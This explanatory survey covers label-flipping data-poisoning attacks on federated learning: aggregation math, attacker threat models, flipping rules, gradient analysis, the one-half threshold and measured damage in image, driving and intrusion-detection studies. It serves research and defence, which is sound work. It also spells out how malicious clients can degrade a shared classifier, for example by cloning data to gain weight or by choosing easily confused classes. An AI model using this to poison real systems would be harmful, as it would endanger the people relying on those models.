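# Label-Flipping Attacks by Malicious Clients in Federated Learning

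## Federated training and the label-flipping client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions holding it. A central server sends the current model to many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server then combines these changes into a new shared model. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google uses the method for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit-risk prediction.

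A label-flipping attack targets the training data, which the server never sees. In supervised learning, every training example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "airplane". An attacker who controls some of the clients changes the labels on their examples, leaves the photographs unchanged and runs the ordinary training software. The server averages the resulting updates with those from the other clients, which pulls the shared classifier towards the false labels.

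### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg). Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the parameters $w_t$, picks a random fraction of the clients and sends $w_t$ to each of them. A selected client $k$ then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples: it takes a small batch, computes which way the parameters must move to reduce the error on that batch, takes a step in that direction, and carries on for one or more passes through its data. If it ends with parameters $w^k$, its update is $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$. The server collects the updates and computes

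$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where the sum runs over the selected clients and $n$ is the number of examples they hold between them. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. This is plain averaging, and a client with twice the data gets twice the weight.

Some studies, such as *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), take the simple mean of the selected clients' parameters instead of weighting them by the amount of data each client holds. In that paper's default set-up, 50 clients share the training data equally, so weighting would make no difference. Five clients take part in each round, and each shifts the model by one fifth of its own update.

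The formula has no term for the quality of an update. Even the weight $n_k$ depends on the client, and Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) point out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that an attacker can inflate it by cloning its dataset. For example, if four honest clients and one malicious client hold 1,000 examples each, the malicious client has a fifth of the weight. If it copies its data until it has 10,000 examples, its share rises to 10,000 out of 14,000, or about 71%.

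The server can't check the labels because the data stays on the clients' devices, which is the purpose of federated training. Often there is no independent record of the right answer either. McMahan and colleagues envisioned tasks whose labels come from the user's own behaviour. On a keyboard, the next word typed is the label for the words before it, and in a photo app, the label may be whether the user deleted or shared the picture. The server receives a long list of numbers from each client, 1,663,370 for the small image network they trained on handwritten digits. Even honest clients' lists differ from one another, because each comes from random batches of a different private dataset.

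The server is kept from seeing clients' labels more by the system's design than by mathematics. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) describes attacks that reconstruct training inputs and their labels from the gradients a client shares. A server that ran such an attack on its own clients would break the promise of privacy that persuaded them to take part. Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides individual updates from the server. Fung and colleagues have to assume that the server doesn't use it, because their defence compares clients' individual updates.

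### What the attacker can do

In the threat model of Tolpegin and colleagues, the attacker controls a percentage of clients, having added its own devices, broken into other people's or bribed their owners. The attacker can change the training data on these clients but cannot read or alter honest clients' data, and it does not change the training code, the loss function or the server's averaging. The server is honest. Because the attack does not use the model's architecture or parameters, a person with no expertise can carry it out. In the simplest version, the attacker only has to flip the labels once, before training begins.

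Label flipping is a form of data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the model update directly, which requires bypassing the device's protections, such as those of the Android operating system, and keeping that access during training. The attacker can then send updates that false labels could not produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training data can produce a gradient of 50, but a model poisoner can simply send that value. Lyu and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning because a model poisoner could directly send any update that flipped labels produce. Label flipping is therefore a weak attack by construction, and a server that withstands it may still be vulnerable to model poisoning by the same number of clients.

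Backdoor attacks also use false labels, but they tie the error to a trigger. The attacker adds a secret pattern, such as a small stamp in one corner, to some training images and gives those images the false label. The trained model classifies clean images normally but misclassifies those with the stamp. The trigger can also be a natural property of the input, such as stripes behind a car. Label flipping changes no pixels and needs no trigger, so the errors fall on ordinary test images. The attacker must be able to change labels, however. If some process certifies that each example belongs to its class, the attacker must instead use what Lyu and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, which alters the inputs imperceptibly and keeps the labels correct.

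### Three rules for flipping

Tolpegin and colleagues study a variant with one source class and one target class. Every malicious client relabels all its source-class examples as the target class. In an airplane-to-bird attack, for example, it labels all its airplanes as birds. The attacker wants the final model to classify airplanes as birds and otherwise behave normally, since damage across all classes would be easier to notice.

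*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) uses a blunter rule, which flips every label a malicious client holds. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may send anything.) With the $C$ classes numbered from 0 to $C-1$, the label $y$ becomes $C-1-y$. For the ten digits, this swaps 0 with 9, 1 with 8, and so on. The attack aims to make the model worse overall, without singling out any class. The paper applies the rule to datasets with two, eight and ten classes, where it changes every label. With an odd number of classes, the middle one maps to itself. Shejwalkar and colleagues give $C-y$ for that case, but taken literally, this maps class 0 to a nonexistent class $C$.

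Shejwalkar and colleagues also propose a dynamic flip. The attacker first trains a surrogate to estimate the shared model, for instance using the clean data of the clients it controls. It then gives each example the label to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability, so two pictures of the same digit can end up with different false labels. This takes more work and some knowledge of the shared model, and the attack did less damage when the surrogate had a different architecture. The researchers tried both flipping rules on each dataset, and which one did more damage varied by dataset.

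Papers differ on whether to call label flipping targeted or untargeted. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) classes it as a targeted attack but uses the $C-1-y$ rule, which Shejwalkar and colleagues count as untargeted. A figure reported for "label flipping" is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

### Accuracy, recall and success rate

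Three measures recur in this literature. Accuracy is the percentage of all test examples that the final model classifies correctly. Source-class recall is the percentage of source-class test examples that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the percentage of source-class test examples that it assigns to the target class.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker relabels 1s as 7s, and the final model is tested on 1,000 handwritten digits, 100 of each. The model reads 60 of the 1s correctly, mistakes 36 for 7s and four for other digits, and gets 90 right for each remaining digit. Source-class recall is 60% and the attack success rate is 36%. Accuracy is 870 out of 1,000, or 87%, which looks respectable even though the model misreads 40% of the 1s. Because the ten classes are equally common, failing on one of them entirely lowers accuracy by at most ten points.

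Fung and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients and one malicious client. Recall on the 1s was 60.7%, and the attack success rate was 35.9%. With a second malicious client, recall on the 1s fell to zero and the attack success rate rose to 96.2%. Accuracy on the other nine digits was then 88.8%, compared with 90.2% with no attack.

An attack success rate also needs a baseline, because models confuse some classes even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 1,000 test images per class, Tolpegin and colleagues' unpoisoned model misclassified 200 dogs as cats but only 16 airplanes as birds. A 20% success rate for dog-to-cat flipping would therefore be no higher than the rate without an attack. When an attack flips every label, there is no single source class, so studies usually report overall accuracy or the error rate.

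### Even and uneven data

Fung and colleagues' experiment was also extreme in how it divided the data. Each honest client held a single digit, so only one had correctly labeled 1s to counter the mislabeled ones. How the classes are spread across clients matters a good deal for this attack.

If training examples are assigned to clients at random, each client holds roughly the same mix of classes, and its local objective matches the global one on average. Researchers call such data independent and identically distributed (IID). Real clients' data is seldom IID because, for example, the data on a phone reflects its owner. Most experiments start from a central dataset, so researchers have to create this unevenness artificially.

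The usual tool for simulating differences in clients' class mixes is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's class mix as $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix and $\alpha$ controls how closely clients follow it. Clients' mixes all approach $p$ as $\alpha$ grows, while each client's data approaches a single randomly chosen class as $\alpha$ nears zero. They split CIFAR-10 this way among 100 clients with 500 images each. Even without an attacker, plain averaging reached an accuracy of 30.1% in their most skewed settings, against 86.0% for centralised training.

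Other researchers divide the data class by class, with a new random draw for each class. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five clients, in which one draw splits a class into shares of 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3%. Clients then differ in both the amount of data they hold and its mix of classes, so plain averaging also gives them different weights.

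Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are hard to compare. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which draws a class mix for each client, calls $\alpha = 0.5$ severe, while Nguyen and colleagues call it moderate, 0.1 and below extreme, and 100 and above nearly even. The formulas also differ. The LoRA paper gives every class the parameter $\alpha$ itself, whereas Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the class's share. With ten equally common classes, 0.5 in the LoRA paper's notation gives the same distribution as 5 in Hsu's. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* does not use the Dirichlet distribution. It divides the clients into as many groups as there are classes and sends each example to its own class's group with probability $p$, 0.5 by default, so a higher $p$, unlike a higher $\alpha$, means more uneven data.

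All of these methods mainly vary the class mix across clients. Real clients also differ in how much data they have and how often they take part. Nguyen and colleagues warn that training with a fixed $\alpha$ often runs faster and more smoothly than a real deployment would. They recommend natural splits where the data allows it, such as grouping handwriting by writer.

### From support vector machines to a standard test

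Research on label flipping began before the attack was applied to federated learning. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, studied an attacker who controls some of the training data of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, then looked for the most damaging labels to flip within a fixed budget. In one test on synthetic data, flipping 20 of 100 training labels at random raised the error rate from 3.2% to 4.0%, while flipping 20 carefully chosen labels raised it to 32.4%.

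Federated versions of the attack mostly replaced that optimisation with simple rules. In 2018, Fung and colleagues relabelled 1s as 7s to test their defence. A year later, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* compared its own, stronger attacks with a fixed label flip, noting that the flip requires no knowledge of how the training data is distributed. By 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues were studying label flipping in its own right.

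A fixed rule for changing labels takes little compute and works with any classifier, so it is a convenient first test for a defence. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) describes the attack as easy to perform and hard to detect. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* tests it alongside two model-poisoning attacks, one reversing the sign of updates and the other adding random noise to them. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence built only for label flipping, cites at least six earlier papers on defences against the same attack.

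## How flipped labels change the shared model

A malicious client runs the same training code as everyone else, so a false label can affect the shared model only through the gradient it produces. The gradient measures how fast the loss, a number measuring the model's error on the training labels, would rise as each parameter increases. Training then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. In the last layer of a softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each class's score is its predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the labeled class, so flipping a label moves that subtraction from the true class to the false one.

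### The gradient at the output layer

The last layer has one neuron for each class. From the features $a$ that the earlier layers extract from an input, neuron $i$ computes a score $o_i = w_i \cdot a + b_i$, where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are its own weights and bias. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

The label is a list $y$ with a 1 at the labelled class and a 0 everywhere else. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is $L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$. All but one of the terms are zero, so if the label names class $\ell$,

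$$L = -\log p_\ell = -o_\ell + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to $o_i$. The first term gives $-1$ if $i$ is the labelled class and 0 otherwise, which is $-y_i$. The second gives $e^{o_i} / \sum_j e^{o_j}$, which is $p_i$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} = p_i - y_i$$

This is also the gradient for the neuron's bias, and multiplying it by $a$ gives the gradient for its weights. The bias gradient is negative at the labelled class and positive at all the others, so a training step raises the score of the labelled class and lowers the rest.

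Suppose a client changes a label from source class $s$ to target class $t$. The image and the model stay the same, so the predicted probabilities do too. The gradient at the source neuron changes from $p_s - 1$, which is negative, to $p_s$, which is positive. The gradient at the target neuron changes from $p_t$, which is positive, to $p_t - 1$, which is negative. Every other neuron keeps its gradient of $p_i$. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the same expression for softmax regression, a classifier with only this one layer. Because the label is only subtracted from the probabilities, a flip always adds 1 to the gradient at the source neuron and subtracts 1 at the target neuron, whatever probability the model gave the correct class.

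For example, the current model might assign a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.7 for dog (the source class), 0.2 for cat (the target class) and 0.1 for a third class. Ten clients each compute the gradient on this photograph, but one of them has relabelled it as a cat.

| | Source | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Honest client's gradient | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
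| Flipping client's gradient | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Average of nine honest and one flipping | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

If each client takes a single step, its update is this gradient times a small negative number that is the same for all clients. The averaged step still raises the dog score, but by a third less than it would without the attacker, and it lowers the cat score by half as much. With four flipping clients out of ten, the averages become +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. The step now lowers the dog score, even though six of the ten clients labelled the dog correctly.

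The flipping client's entries are larger than the honest ones because the model is mostly right, so a false label produces a bigger error than a true one. The entries are still bounded, since $p_i - y_i$ always lies between −1 and 1.

### The one-half rule

With four flipping clients, the dog score falls and then levels off. Let $q$ be the proportion of all source-class training examples that carry the target label. Averaged over those source-class examples, the gradient is $p_s - (1-q)$ at the source neuron, $p_t - q$ at the target neuron and $p_i$ at every other neuron. Every component is zero when the model assigns probability $1-q$ to the source class, $q$ to the target class and zero to the others. With $q = 0.4$, the probability of dog falls from 0.7 and settles at 0.6.

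The pooled loss, taken over all clients' examples together, gives the same answer. If the model cannot tell one source-class input from another, it must give them all the same probabilities, and its average loss on them is

$$-(1-q)\log p_s - q \log p_t$$

Assigning any probability to a third class raises this loss, so $p_t = 1 - p_s$ at the minimum. The derivative with respect to $p_s$ is $-(1-q)/p_s + q/(1-p_s)$, which is zero at $p_s = 1-q$. A classifier outputs its most probable class, so its output stays correct until $q$ passes one half, and then changes for every source-class input at once. At $q = 0.49$, the model would give each dog image only a 51% probability of being a dog, but would still classify every dog correctly.

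The effect of label flipping depends on the share of examples that are flipped, not the share of clients that flip them, although the two coincide when data is even and clients hold equal amounts. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) use this argument in *Federated Art Chase* to explain a sketch-recognition experiment in which clients trained only the last layer. They reason that averaging approximately minimises the pooled loss in this setting, so the prediction should favour the target class only when most of the source-class data carries the target label.

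The rule also applies outside federated training. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, derive a more general threshold for wrong labels in ordinary training sets. If the false labels of a class spread evenly over $s$ other classes, the best possible classifier is unaffected until the flipped share reaches $s/(s+1)$. In a ten-class problem, this threshold is 90% if the false labels spread over all nine wrong classes, but 50% if they all go to one class. A small neural network trained on synthetic data did fail at about 50% in the single-class case. An attacker who gives every flipped example the same false label is thus using the version of the attack that needs the fewest flipped labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a matching result for classes that never overlap, where the best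 classifier is unaffected if and only if the true label remains the most common one for every kind of input.

In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh (2026) find no such threshold for image generators, as opposed to classifiers. They find that damage grows in proportion to the share of source images among those labelled as the target, while the departure from the true target distribution grows only with the square of that share.

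### Why damage appears below one half

Real federated models fail well below the 50% threshold. With data spread evenly across clients, Tolpegin and colleagues saw recall on dogs drop by 25.4 percentage points when 20% of clients relabelled their dogs as cats. When 40% did, the model recognised no dogs. The derivation above assumes that source-class inputs all look alike and unlike those of any other class, that every client takes one step in each round, and that training runs until the model settles, none of which holds in practice.

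Classes overlap, to begin with. Take an image that would be a dog with probability $m_s$ and a cat with probability $m_t$ if all labels were honest. Following Oyen and colleagues, flipping a share $q$ of the dog labels lowers the first figure to $(1-q)m_s$ and raises the second to $m_t + q m_s$. The answer changes once

$$q > \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m_t}{m_s}\right)$$

For a blurry photograph with a 60% chance of being a dog and a 40% chance of being a cat, the two labels become equally likely when a fraction $q = 1/6$ of dog labels are flipped to cat. For a clearer photograph, at 90% and 10%, it takes 44%. Dogs and cats are a favourable pair for the attacker because Tolpegin and colleagues' network often confused them even without an attack. But overlap between classes can't be the whole explanation. The same network rarely mistook airplanes for birds without an attack, yet airplane recall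 fell by 48.3 points when 30% of clients were malicious.

Classes can also overlap early in training, when a network may not have learned to separate dogs from cats even in clear photographs. If there are equal numbers of both, flipping a fraction $q$ of the dog labels to "cat" leaves $1-q$ dog labels for every $1+q$ cat labels, so any flipping makes "cat" the better guess for images the network can't tell apart. The effect should fade as the network learns to separate the two classes. But if a model was accurate to start with, stopping early can protect it, because the flipped labels take time to change its answers. In one run, Perifanis and Pavlidis's model still classified most source-class drawings correctly after 50 rounds, even though well over half of the training examples for that class were mislabelled.

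The server also receives updates from only some clients in each round. If 20 of Tolpegin and colleagues' 50 clients are malicious, the chance that at least three of the five selected are malicious is about 31%. In those rounds, at least 60% of the source-class examples in use carry the false label, and the model moves towards the attacker's side of the threshold. It moves back in other rounds, but it may not settle. Clients that label dogs differently have different objectives, and *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation* (2025) proves for a simple class of bowl-shaped losses that federated averaging with a fixed step size and randomly selected clients does not reach the pooled minimum unless all clients have the same objective.

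Taking several local steps also shifts the point where training settles. At the pooled minimum the clients' gradients cancel, so if each client takes one step, the average step is zero. By the second step the clients have moved to different places, where their gradients need not cancel. Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculates the largest possible error exactly for quadratic losses. For example, if one client's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(x+1)^2$, with its minimum at −1, and the other's is $2(x - \frac{1}{4})^2$, with its minimum at 0.25, their average is lowest at $x = 0$. But if both clients train to completion before the server averages them, the result is $(-1 + 0.25)/2 = -0.375$. The error favours the client with the flatter loss curve, which could be the honest one or the malicious one, so local steps make the one-half rule inexact but don't necessarily help the attacker. Random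 batches add a further error. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) finds that this error remains even when all clients share one objective, and that it adds to the error from disagreement.

One problem with assuming that source-class inputs all look alike is that flips may cluster in one kind of input. If the malicious clients hold most of the photographs of black dogs, then $q$ is above one half for black dogs even if it is low for dogs in general. Oyen and colleagues found that flips concentrated on the examples farthest from any class boundary lowered accuracy considerably, even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong.

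A large network can also learn each training label separately. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, used ordinary centralized training to train image networks until they fit every training label. When 30% of the training dogs were labelled "cat", the trained network classified roughly 30% of the test dogs as cats. In a similar test with another pair of classes, they varied the flipped share from 0 to 100%. The best possible classifier would jump from no errors to complete failure at one half, but the network's error rate rose almost in step with the flipped share. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example would behave the same way. With 30% of the training dogs mislabelled, the training example most similar to a test dog would have the wrong label about 30% of the time.

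How much of this carries over to federated learning depends on how closely the shared model fits its training data. Nakkiran and Bansal did not see the pattern in a related experiment when they stopped training early. Zhu and colleagues randomly flipped CIFAR-10 labels and compared a large network trained in full with a linear classifier trained on features from an existing model. As they flipped more labels, the large network got steadily worse, while the linear classifier hardly changed. A linear classifier of this kind still reached 95.7% accuracy on a version of the dataset in which human annotators had mislabeled 40% of the images. However, those mistakes were not aimed at one class, as an attacker's would be, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that the true label was no longer the most likely one for at most 4% of the images.

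None of these effects alone explains Tolpegin and colleagues' result. With 40% of clients malicious, a model that learned every label separately would fail to recognize about 40% of the dogs, and malicious clients are the majority in fewer than a third of rounds, yet the model failed to recognize any dogs. Their experiment combined a hard pair of classes, few clients per round and a full pass of local training, and it cannot show how much each contributed.

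### Where the attack shows in an update

The disagreement between honest and malicious clients changes the shared model, but it also exposes the malicious clients, increasingly so as training goes on. Both groups train the model towards the same labels for every class except the source and the target. As the model learns those other classes, the error $p_i - y_i$ at their neurons shrinks towards zero for all clients. At the source and target neurons, it can't shrink for both groups, because whatever reduces one group's error increases the other's. This is the central observation in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, whose detector uses only the gradients of those two neurons.

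In the three-class example, the angle between the honest and flipped gradients grows as the model trains. An untrained model gives each class a probability of one third, so the honest and flipped gradients for a dog are $(-\frac{2}{3}, \frac{1}{3}, \frac{1}{3})$ and $(\frac{1}{3}, -\frac{2}{3}, \frac{1}{3})$, at an angle of 120 degrees. At the probabilities in the table above, the angle is about 154 degrees. If one client in ten is flipping labels and the model has settled at probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the gradients are $(-0.1, 0.1, 0)$ and $(0.9, -0.9, 0)$. These point in opposite directions, and the malicious client's gradient is nine times as long, so it cancels the combined gradients of the nine honest clients.

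Actual updates also contain what the client learned from its other images, and how much of the update this common part makes up depends on which parameters the server checks. To measure this, the researchers had one client train twice from the same shared model, a ResNet18 image network with about 11 million parameters. The client trained once with its correct CIFAR-10 labels and once with all its cat images relabelled as dogs.

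| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Source and target neurons | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other output neurons | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

At the source and target neurons, the honest and flipped updates oppose each other, and the flipped one is almost three times as long. Over the whole update, they are practically the same, with an angle of 0.41 degrees between them. The output layer accounts for less than 0.03% of the total length, so even a complete reversal there would barely turn the full vector. Both updates also come from a single client with identical images, whereas honest clients' updates already differ from one another because their data does.

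Flipped labels also affect the earlier layers, because training passes the error backwards from the output. On the way, this error mixes with the errors from all the other classes through the weights in between. Early layers mostly detect features that many classes share, such as edges, and these change little when cats are labelled as dogs. The researchers add that most parameters in a large network are redundant, which further dilutes the difference between malicious and honest updates. They ran two tests with data spread evenly across clients. In a handwritten-digit model with only 22,000 parameters, they could separate 30 malicious updates from 70 honest ones using the whole update. With ResNet18 and six malicious clients out of 20, the whole updates overlapped, but the output layer still separated them cleanly.

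Dilution matters less when clients train only the last layer of an existing model, as in Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment. Their clients send 12,810 parameters out of 970,762, all of them in the layer where the flip is easiest to see. Even there, the sign of a gradient doesn't prove malice. The gradient at the dog neuron's bias is positive for a client that has relabelled all its dogs, but also for an honest client that never had any. Late in training, the malicious client's gradient is larger, because the model still recognises the relabelled images as dogs. The honest client's gradient is close to zero, because the model gives its images almost no probability of being dogs.

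## How damage grows with the number of malicious clients

When clients hold equal amounts of evenly spread data, the one-half rule implies that an attacker should gain almost nothing until it controls half of the clients. In 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues measured how damage grew with the fraction of malicious clients and found damage at fractions well below one half.

### The 2020 measurements

The experiments used two image collections with ten classes each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. Each of 50 clients held an equal, random share of the collection, either 1,000 photographs or 1,200 clothing pictures. Five clients took part in each round, and each made one pass through its data. Training lasted 200 rounds, by which point both networks had stopped improving. When trained on all the data in one place, the eight-layer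 CIFAR-10 network reached 79.9% accuracy, and the smaller Fashion-MNIST network reached 91.75%.

The researchers made between 1 and 25 of the 50 clients malicious (2% to 50%), choosing them at random at the start of each run. They ran each setting ten times and averaged the results. The table shows how much recall on dogs fell when malicious clients relabelled their dogs as cats.

| Malicious fraction | Malicious clients | Loss in dog recall (points) | Chance that a round has three or more malicious clients |
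|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 2 | 3.2 | 0% |
| 10% | 5 | 7.9 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 10 | 25.4 | 4.8% |
| 30% | 15 | 49.5 | 15.2% |
| 40% | 20 | 69.2 | 31.0% |
| 50% | 25 | 69.2 | 50.0% |

The losses come from the paper's table of recall loss by malicious fraction, and the last column follows from how the server picks clients. According to the paper's text, dog recall was 19.7% when 30% of clients were malicious and zero at 40%. Both figures fit the table if recall was 69.2% without an attack. In that case, the curve is flat between 40% and 50% only because recall had already reached zero.

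According to the text, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% without an attack to 74.4% at a malicious fraction of 40%, when the model recognised no dogs. Dogs are a tenth of the test images, so losing 69.2 points of recall on them should lower accuracy by 6.9 points. Accuracy fell by only 3.9, so the model must have classified more images from the other classes correctly. In a separate table of class-by-class changes at a malicious fraction of 10%, dog recall fell by 6.1 points and cat recall rose by 3.0. This suggests that the gain came from cats, since a model that predicts "cat" more often also gets more of the real cats right.

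Fashion-MNIST was less vulnerable than CIFAR-10, though its losses grew less steadily. When malicious clients relabelled coats as shirts, the loss was 7.2 points with 4% of clients malicious, 29.2 at 20%, 28.7 at 30%, 37.1 at 40% and 58.9 at 50%. At 30%, the model still recognised 58.2% of coats, compared with 19.7% of dogs in the CIFAR-10 attack. When trousers were relabelled as dresses, nearly all of the damage appeared between 20% and 30%, as the loss rose from 2.4 to 40.3 points.

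The paper's figures for small malicious fractions are not all consistent. With 10% malicious clients, dog recall falls by 7.9 points in the table by malicious fraction but by 6.1 in the class-by-class table. For airplanes relabelled as birds, the losses in those tables are 10.2 and 6.3 points respectively. The loss for coats is about 20 points in the text but 10.0 in the class-by-class table. These gaps are larger than the spread between runs, since the highest standard deviation for source-class recall in the class-by-class table is 1.45 points. The paper concludes that the attack works even with a small percentage of malicious clients. Its figures support this from about 4% upwards, but at 2% the recorded losses were all below one point, and recall on shirts rose by a point.

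### Rounds with a malicious majority

The steep middle of the curve has a partial explanation in the small number of clients per round. With only five, the malicious share of a round often differs widely from the malicious fraction overall. If $M$ of the 50 clients are malicious, the probability that at least three of the five are malicious is

$$P = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \frac{\binom{M}{j}\binom{50-M}{5-j}}{\binom{50}{5}}$$

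The denominator counts the 2,118,760 possible groups of five. With 15 malicious clients, 321,503 of those groups, or 15.2%, have a malicious majority. Tripling the malicious fraction from 10% to 30% makes a malicious majority more than 30 times as likely. Over 200 rounds, the expected number of rounds with a malicious majority is about 1 when 10% of clients are malicious, 10 at 20%, 30 at 30% and 62 at 40%.

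The one-half rule favours the attacker in these rounds, and recall can drop immediately. Tolpegin and colleagues found that recall could fall by 40 to 60 percentage points from one round to the next when the second round had three or four more malicious clients than the first.

This explains why the curve steepens, but not how high it rises. Suppose dog recall fell to zero in every round with a malicious majority and recovered fully in every other round. The average loss would then be the chance of a malicious majority times 69.2 points, or 3.3 points at a malicious fraction of 20% and 10.5 points at 30%. The measured losses were 25.4 and 49.5 points. Even if two malicious clients out of five were enough to wipe out recall, the loss at 30% would be only about 33 points. At 4%, there are only two malicious clients, so they can't form a majority, but recall still fell by 3.2 points. Rounds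 with a malicious minority must therefore do some of the damage, and part of it must last into later rounds. The overlap between dogs and cats makes this plausible.

When the server picks more clients per round, malicious clients are less likely to form a majority by chance. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 at a time, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in only about 0.8% of rounds. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) used these numbers in a study of road images and still recorded severe damage.

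### Driving

Liu and Papadimitratos trained networks to classify the condition of a road from a vehicle's camera, so that the vehicle can adjust its speed, traction control or suspension in time. They tested six fairly small networks on each of three tasks, including DeiT-Tiny, which uses the transformer architecture common in newer models. They simulated 100 vehicles over 60 rounds, and in each round the selected vehicles made three passes through their data. Depending on the task, malicious vehicles relabelled water on the road as a dry surface, gravel as asphalt, or a severely uneven road as a smooth one.

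On average across these 18 combinations, the attack lowered source-class recall under plain averaging by 42.95 points, from 76.3% to 33.4%. It also raised the attack success rate from 5.2% to 40.9% and lowered overall accuracy by 9.57 points. The loss in recall is close to the 49.5 points for dogs at the same malicious fraction, even though a round with a malicious majority would occur only about once in every two 60-round runs. The comparison isn't exact, because these vehicles held uneven data. A few malicious vehicles with many pictures of wet roads can supply most of the wet-road labels in a round without being a majority of the vehicles.

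All 18 combinations had the same malicious fraction, but the loss in recall ranged from 21.2 to 57.4 points, depending on both the task and the network. On the friction task, where the attack relabeled water as dry road, ResNet-18 lost 27.4 points and the deeper ResNet-34 lost 57.2. On the material task, the same two networks lost 46.8 and 50.3. A result for one network on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage the same malicious fraction will do to another network or on another dataset.

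The more classes a task has, the less a loss of source-class recall lowers overall accuracy. On the three-class unevenness task, the DenseNet-121 network lost 57.4 points of source-class recall and 16.3 points of accuracy. On a combined 27-class task, DeiT-Tiny lost 51.8 points of recall but only 2.1 points of accuracy. An operator watching only accuracy could easily miss the second attack, even though the model had stopped recognising most of the source-class images it used to get right.

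Ben Chaabene (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained three small physical robot cars, one of them malicious, to recognise traffic signs and lights. In the thesis's results table, source-class recall fell from 94.2% to 76.9% and accuracy from 93.7% to 73.9% when the malicious car took part at the highest rate tested. At a lower participation rate, recall was 81.5% and accuracy was 82.3%. The thesis's text also mentions a drop in recall of more than 25%, which the table does not support.

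The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with flipping labels from one class to another. Accuracy is a weighted average of the recall on each class, so if it fell by 19.8 points while source-class recall fell by 17.3, the other classes must have lost more recall on average than the source class. In the larger studies, the source class was affected most. The experiment also had only three cars and one attacker, so it doesn't show how damage grows with the number of attackers, as the larger studies do.

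### Network traffic

Intrusion detection is another common test case. Organisations or devices train a shared model to detect harmful network traffic without revealing their own traffic to one another. An attacker who relabels harmful traffic as normal could cause the shared model to miss it.

Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues (2025), in *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*, tested the attack on connected devices such as sensors and appliances. In a hierarchical system, intermediate servers combine the updates from groups of devices before a central server combines the groups. Accuracy was 95% without malicious clients and fell by 10.53% with a minimal number of malicious clients. This drop is larger than the 3.9 points in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where 40% of clients were malicious. As with images, the attack mainly harmed the classes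 the attackers chose.

Other intrusion-detection experiments point to much weaker effects. In a systematic study, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) found that the damage could be severe or almost absent, depending on the dataset and training settings.

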